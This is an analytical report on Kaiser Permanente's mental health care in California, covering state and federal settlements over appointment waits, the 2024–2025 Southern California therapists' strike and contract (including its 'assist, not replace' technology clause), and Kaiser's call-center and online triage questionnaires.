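| Individual therapy with Kaiser's own therapists | 44% | 18.1 business days | 21.4 business days |
| Individual therapy with outside contractors | 83% | 8.2 business days | 8.6 business days |
| Group therapy | 93% | 5 business days | 5.9 business days |

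In the six months after SB 221's ten-day limit took effect, the average interval between individual therapy appointments was more than twice that limit. The northern strike covered almost ten of those 26 weeks and must have caused part of the delay, but the average was already 19 business days in 2021, before the strike began.

These figures count completed visits, but the law only requires Kaiser to offer a timely appointment. A patient who turned down an early slot for a more convenient one counts as late, so Kaiser's legal compliance was probably better than 44 percent. But the averages leave out patients who gave up and never returned.

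Kaiser's chief executive, Greg Adams, blamed the pandemic's surge in demand, a shortage of professionals, burnout and the strike. Contractors in the same state and year were seeing patients again within about eight business days, which weakens the argument about a shortage, but their caseloads were easier. A Kaiser referral document allowed northern intake staff to refer patients with moderate or moderately severe scores for depression or anxiety to contractors, but not those with severe scores. The sickest patients therefore tended to stay with Kaiser's own therapists, where the waits were longest. Kaiser told the department that the scores did not decide referrals by themselves.

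Group therapy also made the waits look shorter. Clinicians had recommended or considered groups and classes in 70 of the 100 records, and many patients who did not want a group were not offered another treatment or more frequent individual sessions. The department warned that a prompt place in a group could obscure a long wait for the therapy a patient needed.

First appointments had a similar problem. New patients in Northern California generally went through Connect 2 Care, a remote intake program whose clinicians assessed them and passed them on to someone else for treatment. Kaiser counted the assessment as the first appointment and did not track how long patients waited from their request to the first date offered with a treating therapist. Kaiser made the reasonable but limited argument that working out the right treatment is part of care. NUHW shares some responsibility because Kaiser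 had developed the program with the union. Kaiser had also consulted the department, which called the program well-intentioned.

California requires health plans to use criteria from professional associations when deciding how much care a patient needs. The department also looked for these criteria in the 100 records and found them in none. It found patients' self-reported scores instead, including those from Tridiuum, the questionnaire the union had accepted in 2022. Higher scores did not consistently lead to more intensive treatment. Clinicians often settled treatment plans in Microsoft Teams chats, which Kaiser generally deleted after 90 days.

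The department found that Kaiser had introduced standard templates for recording follow-up visits but had not required all therapists to use them, and that therapists could alter them. This fits poorly with the union's July 2022 complaint about drop-down menus, though the menus may have been stricter at some clinics than at others.

### The acknowledgment and the money

Kaiser's acknowledgment that "it lacks sufficient behavioral health providers" covers both its medical groups and its contractors. According to the agreement, this shortage caused excessive waits for individual therapy. The National Union of Healthcare Workers quoted both statements as Kaiser's own in its March 2026 strike notice. The second reads more like the department's conclusion, but Kaiser signed the agreement, which stipulated that its contents were true.

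The acknowledgment confirmed the union's claim that there was a shortage, but it did not commit Kaiser to a particular number of therapists or to the staffing formula the union had sought in bargaining. Kaiser also told the department that it had already made significant progress in expanding its network.

The $50 million fine was the largest the department had ever imposed, according to Capital & Main. The earlier case had brought a $4 million fine. The Sacramento Bee reported that Kaiser owed $40 million at once and the other $10 million only if it failed to meet the terms by the end of a two-year consultation period. The full fine equaled about 0.05 percent of the $91.4 billion in revenue that Kaiser's California health plan had in 2022. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland therapist who had bargained for the union in 2022, told Capital & Main that the deal could make Kaiser "a leader in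 mental health care, rather than a serial violator."

Kaiser also promised to invest $150 million over five years. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Kaiser Permanente Community Behavioral Health Initiative* describes the investment's purpose as expanding treatment for all Californians, though much of the press described it as money for Kaiser's own services. The department didn't approve the investment plan until June 2026, more than two and a half years after the settlement, so the $150 million can't account for any earlier improvement in waits.

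### The corrective plan

Kaiser's remaining obligation was a corrective plan covering eight areas: oversight of the medical groups, access, the provider network, complaints, preparation for strikes, parity, communication with members and continuous review. Kaiser had to hire an outside consultant by February 1, 2024, and the department was to receive quarterly progress reports, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers' *Kaiser Mental Health Settlement*.

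The corrective work went slowly. The California Department of Managed Health Care received Kaiser Permanente's *Corrective Action Work Plan* (2024) on August 15, 2024, ten months into the two-year consultation period, and Kaiser updated it in March 2025. The department's *Determination re Request for Consultation Period Extension* (2025) records that Kaiser gave notice in April 2025 that it intended to extend the period. In November, Kaiser Permanente (2025) announced that the plan would run until October 11, 2026, and said the extra year was granted in recognition of its progress and to allow time to document it.

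In October 2025 the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained that the department had not released any quarterly reports. The union also said that the department's February 2025 survey report had found 19 of 20 deficiencies still uncorrected. That survey covered record keeping, intake and oversight as well as waiting times, so the count does not show that appointments were still late.

Kaiser told the department that in July 2020 it had completed the corrective plan from its 2017 agreement. Less than two years later, the department opened the survey that led to the $200 million settlement.

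### The federal settlement of February 2026

The US Department of Labor enforces parity law for private employers' health plans. The law also covers non-numerical limits, such as how a plan builds its network or decides whether therapy should continue. The department's benefits agency alleged that Kaiser had failed to maintain adequate access to providers and had used patient questionnaires to improperly deny coverage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Kaiser Settles Mental Health Probes With Labor Department* (2026).

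In the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser acknowledged that it had at times failed to oversee the medical groups properly and that providers "may have been permitted to rely on" questionnaire scores in deciding how much care patients got. Kaiser did not admit to violating parity law, and the department agreed not to issue findings in its three investigations. The federal case therefore supports the union's complaints about access less directly than the state case does. When the department reached the deal, the Trump administration had paused enforcement of parts of a Biden-era parity rule, as PLANSPONSOR reported.

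Kaiser must repay patients at least $28.3 million for mental health care they bought outside its network. It also pays a penalty of $2.8 million, half the usual rate, for a total of about $31 million. Payments since July 30, 2025, count toward the minimum, and Kaiser may use the claims process it had already set up under the state settlement. It has to notify five groups of patients:

- those who filed a complaint or appeal because they could not get treatment in Kaiser's network;
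- those whose claims for outside treatment Kaiser had denied on certain grounds;
- those who had an intake appointment but no follow-up within three months;
- those who had an intake and exactly four follow-up visits;
- those who used the E-Visit, Kaiser's online questionnaire for anxiety and depression, were directed to self-help without contact details for booking, and had no appointment in the next three months.

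Patients who received a notice still had to file a claim. The deadline was July 30, 2026, and claimants had to show that they had tried and failed to get suitable care from Kaiser and had then paid or owed money for necessary treatment received elsewhere between January 2021 and September 2024. Kaiser subtracts the usual copayments and deductibles, and patients who accept the money give up further claims over the same treatment. People who went without treatment because they could not afford an outside therapist receive no payment.

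The rules for judging claims are stricter on Kaiser than state law in one respect. The state law, SB 221, allows a longer wait if a clinician notes that it would do no harm, but Kaiser must disregard such notes when it reviews outpatient claims from people who complained, had a claim denied or got no follow-up.

The treating clinician must decide how much therapy a current patient needs and for how long, and may not base that decision solely on questionnaire scores. Outside and in-house providers may not use a set number of sessions to trigger a review that could end a patient's therapy, unless Kaiser discloses such reviews in its plan documents and applies them in parity with medical care. Kaiser must also make reasonable efforts to maintain an adequate network, recruiting where necessary, but the settlement again sets no hiring number.

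Another term of the federal settlement requires Kaiser to develop a process to stop assigning intakes to clinicians when new patients would prevent them from seeing existing patients within the legal limits. This closely resembles a proposal that NUHW made in 2021 and gave up in the 2022 contract. Kaiser only has to report to the department for two years.

The reports will compare mental health care with medical care. A clinic passes if at least 80 percent of its first appointments take place on time. For follow-up visits, Kaiser will submit the results of a survey of providers, which is weaker evidence than a count of appointments.

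### Kaiser's progress reports

Kaiser itself writes the progress reports that the DMHC publishes, though Boston Consulting Group, an outside consultant, also reports to the department. Only the first progress report, which covered two quarters, gives overall compliance figures. In it, Kaiser said it had met or exceeded the requirements for first, follow-up, urgent and non-urgent care between December 2024 and March 2025, with results from 89 to 100 percent.

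Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026), the latest available, extends the claim of full compliance to December 2025 but gives no percentages. According to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, Kaiser repeated in July 2026 that it now consistently met the timely-access law and said it had invested more than $2 billion since 2020 in mental health facilities and provider networks.

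Patients in the north have had a single phone number for mental health care since the winter of 2025–2026. Kaiser had audited more than 50,000 treatment plans by the end of 2025, and it has added thousands of outside providers. Of the patients it refers to contractors, it books over 98 percent directly into an appointment in the south and about 60 percent in the north. Contractors were already seeing patients much sooner than Kaiser's own clinics in 2022, so sending more patients to them has probably shortened the average wait.

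The range of 89 to 100 percent is harder to interpret. The southern therapists were on strike throughout those four months, so Kaiser was reporting near-complete compliance while many of its own therapists were absent. Replacement staff and contractors may have covered their work. If so, the range is weak evidence of how soon patients could see a Kaiser therapist in normal times. Kaiser also did not break the range down by region, by type of visit or by whether its own staff or contractors provided the care.

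After each session, the therapist records a recommendation for follow-up care, which may be individual therapy or something else. If it is individual therapy, the therapist must then confirm either that the patient should return within ten days or that a longer gap would do no harm. Kaiser conducts monthly audits to check whether patients get a booking within the recommended time.

A hypothetical example shows how much these entries can affect the rate. Suppose 100 patients finish a session, and their therapists recommend a group or class to 30 of them and individual therapy to 70. The therapists note that a longer wait would not harm 40 of the 70, who return after five weeks. The other 30 should return within ten business days, and 27 do. Kaiser could report that 90 percent of patients who needed a prompt visit got one, or that 67 of the 70, about 96 percent, returned within the legal limit.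 But only 39 percent of the 70 had another individual session within ten business days, which is lower than Kaiser's share in 2022.

Many of those 40 patients might do well on a session every five weeks. The rate is misleading only if therapists write the note because their schedules are full, as the union alleged in 2022. In its corrective plan, Kaiser agreed to count separately the patients who declined a timely appointment, those who had none available and no note, and those who had none available but did have a note. These counts could show whether the allegation is true, but the progress reports do not include them. The reports also do not update the average interval between individual sessions, last published as 21.4 business days for late 2022, so there is no direct way to tell whether that wait has fallen.

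The reports also don't show how many of the patients Kaiser refers to outside contractors actually connect with one. Kaiser was still developing a report on this, although the state had criticized the lack of such data in 2023. Kaiser was also still testing whether it could book several appointments in advance, which would give patients a course of treatment instead of one return visit at a time. It expected results in the third quarter of 2026.

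### Rula and the length of treatment

When a patient's therapy ends, that patient no longer waits for follow-up visits, and the freed appointments shorten the wait for others. Early in 2024 the union accused Kaiser of ending therapy too soon at Rula Health, a network of contracted therapists who see Kaiser patients by video. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare*, NUHW told the DMHC that Kaiser had directed Rula to review regularly whether patients still needed therapy, based on patients' reports of their own symptoms instead of the criteria required by law. The union said Kaiser imposed no such reviews on other outpatient care.

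Kaiser replied that it did not limit the number of sessions and that questionnaires were never the only factor. Rula said its therapists made all clinical decisions together with their patients. But Jaklynn Fuentes-Soto, a 25-year-old student in Chino with major depressive disorder, told the newspaper that her sessions with Rula were about to end, although her therapist thought she should continue. She could keep the therapist only by paying out of pocket, which she did not think she could afford.

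One patient's account cannot show how common this was. The DMHC said its enforcement office was looking into the complaint. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2024) filed another that December, during the southern strike, alleging that violations by Rula and other contractors affected thousands of patients. The federal settlement later gave the union's account some support. It does not name Rula, but its restrictions on questionnaire scores and on reviews after a set number of sessions cover the same practices. The decision to notify patients who had exactly four follow-up visits also suggests that investigators suspected a cutoff around four visits.

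### Therapists' accounts in 2026

At a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing in July 2026, Kaiser clinicians said that distraught patients still waited weeks for an appointment with a person. Kaiser declined to attend, so the supervisors could not question it about its compliance figures. The clinicians were negotiating a contract, which gave them an interest in describing the service as poor, but they also see patients whose long waits can be hidden by an average.

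Marcucci-Morris, who had welcomed the state settlement in 2023, was among the critics. She told CalMatters that she typically saw patients about two weeks after Kaiser's new triage system had screened them. Two weeks is ten business days, so a typical visit would be on time under state law, but she objected that the system had wrongly classified some seriously ill patients as able to wait that long.

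## The 196-day strike in Southern California, 2024–2025

About 2,400 Kaiser therapists in Southern California were on strike from October 21, 2024, until early May 2025. They wanted what their northern colleagues already had, mainly more time between appointments and a traditional pension. The new contract gave them part of this. It also included a short article on new technology, which the union did not mention when it announced the deal.

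### Why the south struck two years later

The southern therapists had their own contract, which they ratified on March 18, 2022, five months before the northern strike began. It covered 1,900 people, according to Kaiser Permanente (2022). It barred them from joining the northern strike and ran until September 30, 2024. In the meantime, the northern therapists won their 20 percent allowance for indirect patient care time. The southern contract, printed in NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement*, had no article on such time.

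In its strike notice, NUHW (2024) said that Kaiser guaranteed therapists seven hours a week for notes, messages and preparation in Northern California and only two in Southern California, a difference of an hour per workday. Suppose a therapist in each region works 40 hours a week, spends two of them in meetings and fills the remaining time with one-hour appointments. The northern therapist would see 31 patients and have about 13.5 minutes per patient for this other work, while the southern therapist would see 36 and have just over three minutes for each.

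The same arithmetic explains why Kaiser resisted. If southern therapists each saw 31 patients a week instead of 36, Kaiser would need about 16 percent more of them to offer the same number of appointments.

Kaiser's public figures made the union's demand look much larger. Kaiser said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the union wanted full-time therapists to spend at least 19 hours a week, nearly half their time, not seeing patients. The IE Voice reported another Kaiser figure, 40 percent of the week. The union called that figure false because northern therapists got only seven hours. The two sides were probably counting different things. If Kaiser's 19 hours included meetings, training and other time without patients, southern therapists already spent about 14 hours a week that way, and the union was asking for five more.

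The pension gap dated from the 2015 contract. Southern therapists hired before then kept the traditional pension, which pays 1.45 percent of their average pay near the end of their careers for each year worked. A therapist with 20 years of service and an average of $100,000 would receive $29,000 a year for life. For therapists hired later, Kaiser pays 6 percent of salary into an investment account, or $120,000 over 20 years at $100,000 a year, before investment gains or losses. Kaiser also matches more of the newer therapists' own savings, up to 3 percent of pay instead of 1.25 percent, but this makes up only a small part of the difference.

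NUHW said these newer therapists were Kaiser's only employees in California without a pension, apart from a small group of pharmacists. It also said Kaiser paid mental health staff up to 40 percent less than other caregivers whose jobs required less education. That was the widest gap the union had found, and the typical gap may have been much smaller.

The union also complained about staffing. The Militant's *Back strike by Southern California Kaiser workers* quotes its claim that Kaiser employed about 40 percent fewer mental health workers in Southern California than in Northern California. The sizes of the two bargaining units do not support this claim. The southern unit had 2,400 members in 2024, and the northern unit had about 2,000 in 2022 and 2,400 in 2026. A narrower count might show a gap, because the southern unit includes medical social workers and others who do not provide therapy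 in psychiatry clinics.

### What the turnover figures can prove

The union's best evidence came from Kaiser's own personnel data. NUHW (2024) reported that Kaiser had hired 1,508 mental health professionals in the south since January 2021 and that 367 of them, about one in four, had left by the fall of 2024. Of those 367, 64 percent left within a year of being hired. These roughly 235 people made up about 16 percent of all the new hires, and some of those still employed had not yet been there a year.

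These figures show that Kaiser was losing many of the therapists it recruited, but the unit still grew by about a quarter, from 1,900 in March 2022 to about 2,400 in October 2024. Whether that was enough depends on how many patients wanted therapy and how long they waited, which turnover data do not measure. Turnover does harm patients directly, though, because a patient whose therapist leaves has to start again with someone else.

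The union also said that therapists without the traditional pension were twice as likely to leave as those with it. But everyone with the pension had joined Kaiser before 2015, so the union was comparing newer therapists with those who had at least ten years' service. New employees usually leave at higher rates than veterans, with or without a pension. Isolating the pension's effect would require comparing therapists with similar lengths of service.

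Therapists in Northern California had kept their pensions, but departures still rose sharply before the 2022 strike, which also suggests that a pension was not enough to retain therapists.

The union also reported that 40 southern therapists had left over the previous year for telehealth jobs with Kaiser in Northern California, where they got better pay, more time for indirect care and a pension. Since they were still doing therapy for Kaiser, the better terms are a likely reason for their moves, though some may mainly have wanted to work from home. They made up less than 2 percent of the unit.

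### Six months on strike

The two sides disagreed about who had delayed the talks. NUHW said Kaiser had refused to start bargaining until late July 2024, two months before the contract expired. Kaiser accused the union of dragging out the negotiations and of threatening to strike before they had begun. LAist's *Kaiser mental health workers prepare to strike, this time in Southern California* reported that the union gave formal notice on October 10, eleven days before the walkout. According to the union, the two sides did not bargain between late October and mid-January.

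Kaiser told patients they could see another licensed therapist in its network if their own was on strike, according to KQED. In its later report to the DMHC, Kaiser said it had reviewed charts and monitored outgoing calls to check how its staff rescheduled every patient affected by the strike. It also set deadlines for resolving complaints that patients or staff had escalated. The department had demanded precautions of this kind after the northern strike.

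Legislators were not convinced. Labor Notes' *Long Strike Yields Big Gains for Kaiser Mental Health Workers* describes a letter in which state senate leader Mike McGuire and 20 senators wrote that Kaiser was cancelling therapy sessions at "an alarming rate." Assembly speaker Robert Rivas also wrote to Kaiser's chief executive in December, Healthcare Dive reported.

The union also continued to press regulators, complaining about Kaiser's contractors in December and, in April 2025, about how Kaiser triaged new patients. In March, Kaiser Permanente (2025) accused the union of misleading the public and said that the DMHC had found no new deficiencies in its mental health care.

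In a statement after the strike, quoted in Courthouse News' *SoCal Kaiser mental health workers vote to end six-month strike* (2025), Kaiser said that during the strike it had dealt with urgent needs within 48 hours and seen patients with non-urgent needs within six days on average. It said visits had risen by 10 percent over the same period, largely because of outside providers in a network of more than 13,000.

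Kaiser's account and the senators' complaint can both be true. If Kaiser cancels a patient's session with a therapist she has seen for a year and books her with someone new, she has lost an appointment even though Kaiser has still provided a visit. The average wait of six days also does not account for patients who paused therapy until their own therapist returned. The 10 percent increase is hard to interpret without knowing which periods Kaiser compared or how many visits were with therapists who had kept working.

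If the figure is right, it weakens Kaiser's old argument about a shortage of therapists, because the company found enough outside therapists to provide more visits than before while much of its own staff was on strike. Jim Clifford, a striking counselor in San Diego, told Labor Notes that Kaiser was paying replacement therapists $13,000 a week. Before the strike, a psychiatric social worker outside San Diego earned between about $1,800 and $2,700 for a 40-hour week. Clifford also said that Kaiser had spent more on the strike than a settlement would have cost, but this is impossible to judge without knowing how many replacements it hired.

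In February 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom called for mediation, arguing that the Los Angeles area needed all its mental health workers after January's wildfires. The strike went on for almost three more months. Eight workers held a five-day hunger strike, in Los Angeles according to GovTech. NUHW said the talks picked up after the hunger strike, in the last two weeks before the settlement.

By then Mark Ghaly, Newsom's former health secretary, and Darrell Steinberg, who had mediated the end of the northern strike, were mediating between the two sides. The joint statement *Kaiser Permanente and the National Union of Healthcare Workers Reach Tentative Agreement* (NUHW, 2025), dated May 4, called the mediators' support "instrumental." The hunger strike may have added urgency, but the mediators are the only cause of the breakthrough that both sides named.

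The therapists began returning to work on May 8. Sal Rosselli, by then the union's president emeritus, told Courthouse News that Kaiser appeared to have erased messages patients had sent their therapists during the strike. He said Kaiser had also given therapists new patients in place of their old ones and told them not to contact former patients unless the patients contacted them first. Kaiser responded in general terms that the union was misrepresenting the facts.

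### The contract of May 2025

The members ratified the contract by 1,937 votes to 31, according to NUHW. Many news reports gave a tally of 1,799 to 24, which was the count a day before voting closed. About 82 percent of the unit voted.

The full text, NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), differs from the earlier terms mainly in these respects:

| Term | Before the strike | 2025 contract |
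|---|---|---|
| Indirect patient care time, full-time therapist | Two guaranteed hours a week, by the union's account | Seven hours a week, five of them closed to booking by managers |
| Retirement benefit for staff hired since 2015 | 6% of pay into an investment account | 6% of pay into a cash balance plan from 2027 |
| Bilingual pay | $1 an hour | $1.50 an hour |
| Use of outside providers | Allowed if it eliminated no union positions | At Kaiser's sole discretion, with terms for layoffs |
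| New technology | No article | Notice to the union, committee review and the "assist, not replace" clause |

The raises are 5.5 percent on ratification, 5.5 percent in October 2025, 5 percent in October 2026 and 4 percent in October 2027. The union added them up to 20 percent, but each raise applies to pay that the earlier ones have already increased:

1.055 × 1.055 × 1.05 × 1.04 ≈ 1.215

The total pay increase is about 21.5 percent. A psychiatric social worker who started at $44.52 an hour before the strike would start at $54.11 from October 2027. Staff with 20 or 25 years' service also get new pay steps, each worth another 2 percent.

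The contract formally dates from October 1, 2024, but the first raise took effect only after ratification, so the therapists got no back pay. Full-time staff received a $2,500 bonus. A therapist who struck for all 28 weeks lost a little over half a year's pay. Over the life of the contract, the four raises add about the same amount to what a therapist would have earned at pre-strike rates. Kaiser would have given some raise without a strike, so on pay alone, that therapist will probably still have a net loss in 2028. The higher rates continue after that, and this comparison excludes the value of the other gains.

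NUHW described the result as five guaranteed hours of indirect care time, more than double the old figure but fewer than the seven in Northern California. Full-time therapists are allotted seven hours, but managers may book patients into two of them, so how close Southern California therapists came to their goal depends on how often managers do that. The allowance covers only the psychiatry department, shrinks for therapists who provide less individual and family therapy, and took effect in early November 2025, 180 days after ratification.

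The new retirement plan is closer to the old investment account than to the traditional pension. From January 2027, Kaiser will credit the newer therapists with 6 percent of their pay each year, the same rate as before. It will also credit the return on the plan's investments, up to 9 percent a year, and guarantee that the final balance is at least the sum of the pay credits. For the therapist earning $100,000 for 20 years, the guaranteed minimum is $120,000, or about four years of payments from the traditional pension.

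Kaiser thus takes over the risk of investment losses, as the union said, and therapists give up any return above 9 percent. Therapists who leave the unit before December 31 lose that year's pay credit. Clifford said the members had regained "a defined benefit pension," though the union conceded that it was less generous than the one most Kaiser employees had.

The therapists did not win equal pay with medical staff either. After the settlement, NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* put the gap at up to 50 percent, citing physical therapists as an example. Before the strike, the union had put it at up to 40 percent, and the mental health therapists' raise of more than 20 percent should not have widened it. Either the union had changed its comparison or the physical therapists had received larger raises.

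The contract also lacked a staffing guarantee, as Labor Notes, which strongly supported the strike, acknowledged. A joint committee may recommend ways to forecast staffing needs, but Kaiser does not have to hire when patients wait too long. The union again turned to the legislature, sponsoring one bill to make it easier for Kaiser patients to recover the cost of outside treatment and another to expose differences in pay between mental health and medical staff. Kaiser declined to attend an Assembly hearing on its mental health services that week and sent a two-page letter, which Mia Bonta, who chaired the hearing, crumpled into a ball.

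The union's biggest concession was on outside providers. The previous contract let Kaiser use subcontractors as long as this did "not result in the elimination of bargaining unit positions." The new one lets Kaiser change its model of care and maintain an outside network "in its sole discretion." Kaiser may send patients to that network if it judges that timely appointments are unavailable or that a referral would improve their care or access to care.

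If this eliminates union jobs, Kaiser must give 60 days' notice and preference for other openings, and offer three months' pay and benefits to those who sign a release of claims. It must also meet once a year with up to eight therapists to hear their views on the model of care.

The union left this out of its announcement of the contract. Kaiser highlighted it in its own statement and called the expanded use of outside providers during the strike "part of the future way we will deliver care." A shortage of therapists in Southern California was one reason for the strike, but the contract made it easier for Kaiser to manage with fewer of them.

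### The "assist, not replace" clause

The contract also has an article on technology, a term that expressly includes artificial intelligence. In it, both sides acknowledge that the use of new technology "is not intended to replace, but to assist bargaining unit employees" in caring for patients. The previous contract had no such article, so the negotiators must have agreed on the wording between the start of talks in late July 2024 and the settlement of May 4, 2025.

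The technology clause was a minor part of the dispute. NUHW named patient care time, wages and pensions as its three core strike issues, and Kaiser described the union's demands in much the same way. The union's long announcement of the ratification and the reports on the settlement by Courthouse News, Healthcare Dive and Labor Notes do not mention technology. *Kaiser mental health workers return after historic strike, citing gains and gaps*, de Marco's report for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, does not mention it either. The clause became prominent only later, when Kaiser refused to accept it in Northern California, as NUHW reported in 2026.

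Part of the southern clause's wording may come from nurses' contracts. National Nurses United had for years sought terms requiring technology to be consistent with "safe, therapeutic, and effective patient care," and the clause contains the same phrase, though that does not prove the negotiators borrowed it. The nurses' language also describes technology as intended to complement nurses' skills.

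The clause states an intention, so it is much weaker than a ban on layoffs. Suppose Kaiser introduces software that screens new patients and a year later needs 50 fewer therapists. If the contract banned layoffs caused by technology, the union would have to show that the software had led to the job losses. Under the actual clause, Kaiser could reply that it had bought the software to help therapists and had not intended the job losses. If Kaiser left 50 positions vacant as people resigned, the union would have even less to object to.

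In the same contract, Kaiser accepted a firmer limit on replacing therapists with volunteers than on replacing them with AI. Under the article on union representatives, volunteer programs "shall not be utilized to displace bargaining unit employees" or to reduce their hours. The technology article contains one unqualified promise, that new technology will not put any employee's license in jeopardy.

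Kaiser's other firm duties are procedural. It must notify the union before it introduces or modifies technology that materially affects therapists' working conditions and practice, though the article sets no minimum notice period. If the union asks, Kaiser must involve a joint committee to ensure that the technology is used in line with the article's principles. The committee for behavioral health has four managers and four union members, so the union members cannot outvote the managers. It meets twice a quarter and develops recommendations.

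The article still helps the union. It covers all new technology, so the union can demand notice and a review without first proving that a particular questionnaire or program counts as AI. It also states a purpose that therapists can hold Kaiser to, both publicly and in a grievance.

Therapists laid off because of technology would have less protection than those who lose work to outside providers. The 60 days' notice and three months' severance apply only when the use of outside providers eliminates positions. For other layoffs, the contract requires two weeks' notice or pay for anyone with more than a year of service, along with seniority rights to vacancies and to some junior colleagues' jobs. The law may require longer notice of a mass layoff.

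The union later overstated the clause. In a fact sheet for San Francisco officials, NUHW (2026) quoted Kaiser as having agreed that the use of new technologies "is not to replace but to assist" therapists. The quotation omits the word "intended," so a statement about Kaiser's aims reads as a statement about what its technology will do.

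## Scripts, online questionnaires and recording software in Kaiser's mental health care

Kaiser patients seeking mental health care used to speak first to a licensed therapist by phone. The union says most now speak to a call-center employee or fill in an online form instead. The change came in stages, so therapists and news reports date it to 2023 or 2024. Kaiser began taking therapists off the first call in Southern California in 2019. In Northern California, it introduced the E-Visit, its online questionnaire for anxiety and depression, in late 2023 and a new phone line in January 2024.

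### The call with a triage clinician

In a complaint to the DMHC dated July 17, 2025, NUHW (2025) described how the first call used to work in the north. In 10 to 15 minutes, sometimes longer, a therapist took a brief history, asked about thoughts of harming oneself or others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step: the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, a routine one within ten business days, an outside provider or a specialty such as addiction medicine. Therapists new to triage spent four weeks observing an experienced colleague and generally needed a year to become fully competent.

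Suppose a patient named Dana has slept badly for two months and has had thoughts of suicide on and off, most recently eight days ago. She is ashamed of them and calls Kaiser intending to talk only about sleep. When the triage therapist asks whether she has thought of harming herself, she says "not really." A therapist who notices the hesitation can ask what she means and whether she had such thoughts earlier. Dana gets urgent care if she then discloses them and a routine appointment if she doesn't.

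Both outcomes are realistic. More than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior may never tell anyone, according to *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues, 2025). *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* found that, of 48 adolescents who had reported suicidal thoughts as they occurred, 42 percent denied them on a follow-up survey and 35 percent denied them in a follow-up interview.

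Having a licensed therapist on the first call did not guarantee prompt treatment either. KFF Health News' *Despite Quick Fixes, Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Care Still Lags* described patients who had a phone intake with a therapist in the Connect 2 Care program, then often waited four to eight weeks to see the therapist who would treat them, to whom they had to tell their story again. The union now blames call-center triage for making patients repeat themselves, but they already had to do so when therapists handled the intake.

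### The "One Mental Health" line

Since January 2024, new patients who call a northern clinic have reached a line called "One Mental Health." Telephone service representatives, who need only a high school diploma, answer it from home. Their calls typically last less than three minutes. The line began taking calls from returning patients in February 2025.

Kaiser refused to give the union the representatives' scripts, but whistleblowers supplied photographs, which NUHW included in its complaint. Callers hear one to four questions, depending on their answers. The first question for adults is about thoughts of hurting oneself or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days." Callers who mention anxiety or depression get further questions about the past two weeks, taken from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. One version also includes a question about hearing voices that tell the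 caller to hurt someone. Parents calling about a child get a separate script.

If a caller reports thoughts of harm, the representative must immediately transfer the call to a Regional Triage Center, where licensed therapists work remotely. This supports Kaiser's statement that clerical staff pass emergencies to clinicians. It also means NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged* exaggerates when it says Kaiser has stopped using licensed therapists to assess people seeking care.

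Representatives book a routine intake for most other callers. They may instead refer them to an outside company such as AbleTo, or to ADAPT, Kaiser's short-term therapy program, both of which are meant for milder cases. Since April 2025 they have also booked urgent appointments. A psychiatry manager in Oakland wrote to staff that representatives could do this if patients felt worse or asked for an urgent appointment.

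Dana last had suicidal thoughts eight days ago, so she can truthfully answer no to the first question. The representative has no reason to ask about earlier thoughts and books her a routine intake.

Something very similar happened to a real patient in early 2025, according to the therapist who later saw her. The patient had attempted suicide shortly before calling, but more than five days earlier, so she answered no to the question about the past five days. Her intake was more than a week later. Within minutes, the therapist placed her on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and a hospital admitted her the same day. Therapists told the union that they knew of no scientific basis for the five-day window.

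In its first triage complaint, dated April 8, 2025, NUHW (2025) said clerks in Southern California ask callers yes-or-no questions and enter the answers into a screening program from Tridiuum, a company now called Lucet. The program uses the answers to calculate how serious the case is and prompts the clerk to book a particular kind of care. A Kaiser slide describes its "built in logic and algorithm that identifies acuity range of patient."

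The union also attached a 75-page training document for clerks, dated November 2024. Most of it covers how to record appointment offers, but it includes an instruction to screen psychiatry patients so that clerks can offer Rula, Lucet or ADAPT "before scheduling internally." The screening, which patients may decline, therefore helps Kaiser send patients to outside providers as well as sort them by urgency.

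Northern therapists already used a Tridiuum questionnaire before appointments, and the union had accepted it. A clinician there could look at the results before meeting the patient. The union says that in the southern call center a clerk acts on the results, and that in most cases no therapist reviews the clerk's decision.

### The E-Visit

Instead of calling, patients in Northern California can log in to Kaiser's website and choose "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms. NUHW (2026) included screenshots of the next steps in its July 20 complaint.

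The first page warns that the E-Visit is only for non-urgent concerns. It tells patients to call 911 in an emergency and to phone their clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms. Patients already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist cannot continue.

The questionnaire has 15 multiple-choice questions about the past two weeks, eight from the PHQ-9 and the seven that make up the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. In the usual scoring, each answer is worth from 0 points for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day." The one PHQ-9 question missing from the E-Visit is about thoughts of death or self-harm. The union collected the results of four completed questionnaires:

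| Date, 2026 | Depression score, out of 24 | Anxiety score, out of 21 | What the E-Visit offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | 1 | 1 | Stress-management support, self-care apps, classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| June 1 | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| April 23 | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| June 5 | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

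On June 8 the questionnaire ended after the first page, which has four questions. The June 5 patient gave the worst possible answer to every question and still was not told how soon an appointment would be. The four results fit a simple rule that sorts patients by score, but they are too few to establish the exact cutoffs.

The two middle scores led to the same offer, though one counts as mild and the other as moderate. Romeo (2026) reported in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*, for Capital & Main, that Meru Health's program lasts 12 weeks and includes up to four video sessions with a therapist, along with short videos and exercises.

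Dana reads the warning on the first page but does not think it applies to her. If she answers "several days" to every question, she scores 8 for depression and 7 for anxiety and would probably get the Meru Health offer. If she plays down her symptoms further, she might get only apps and classes after four questions. She would not have to answer a question about suicide in either case.

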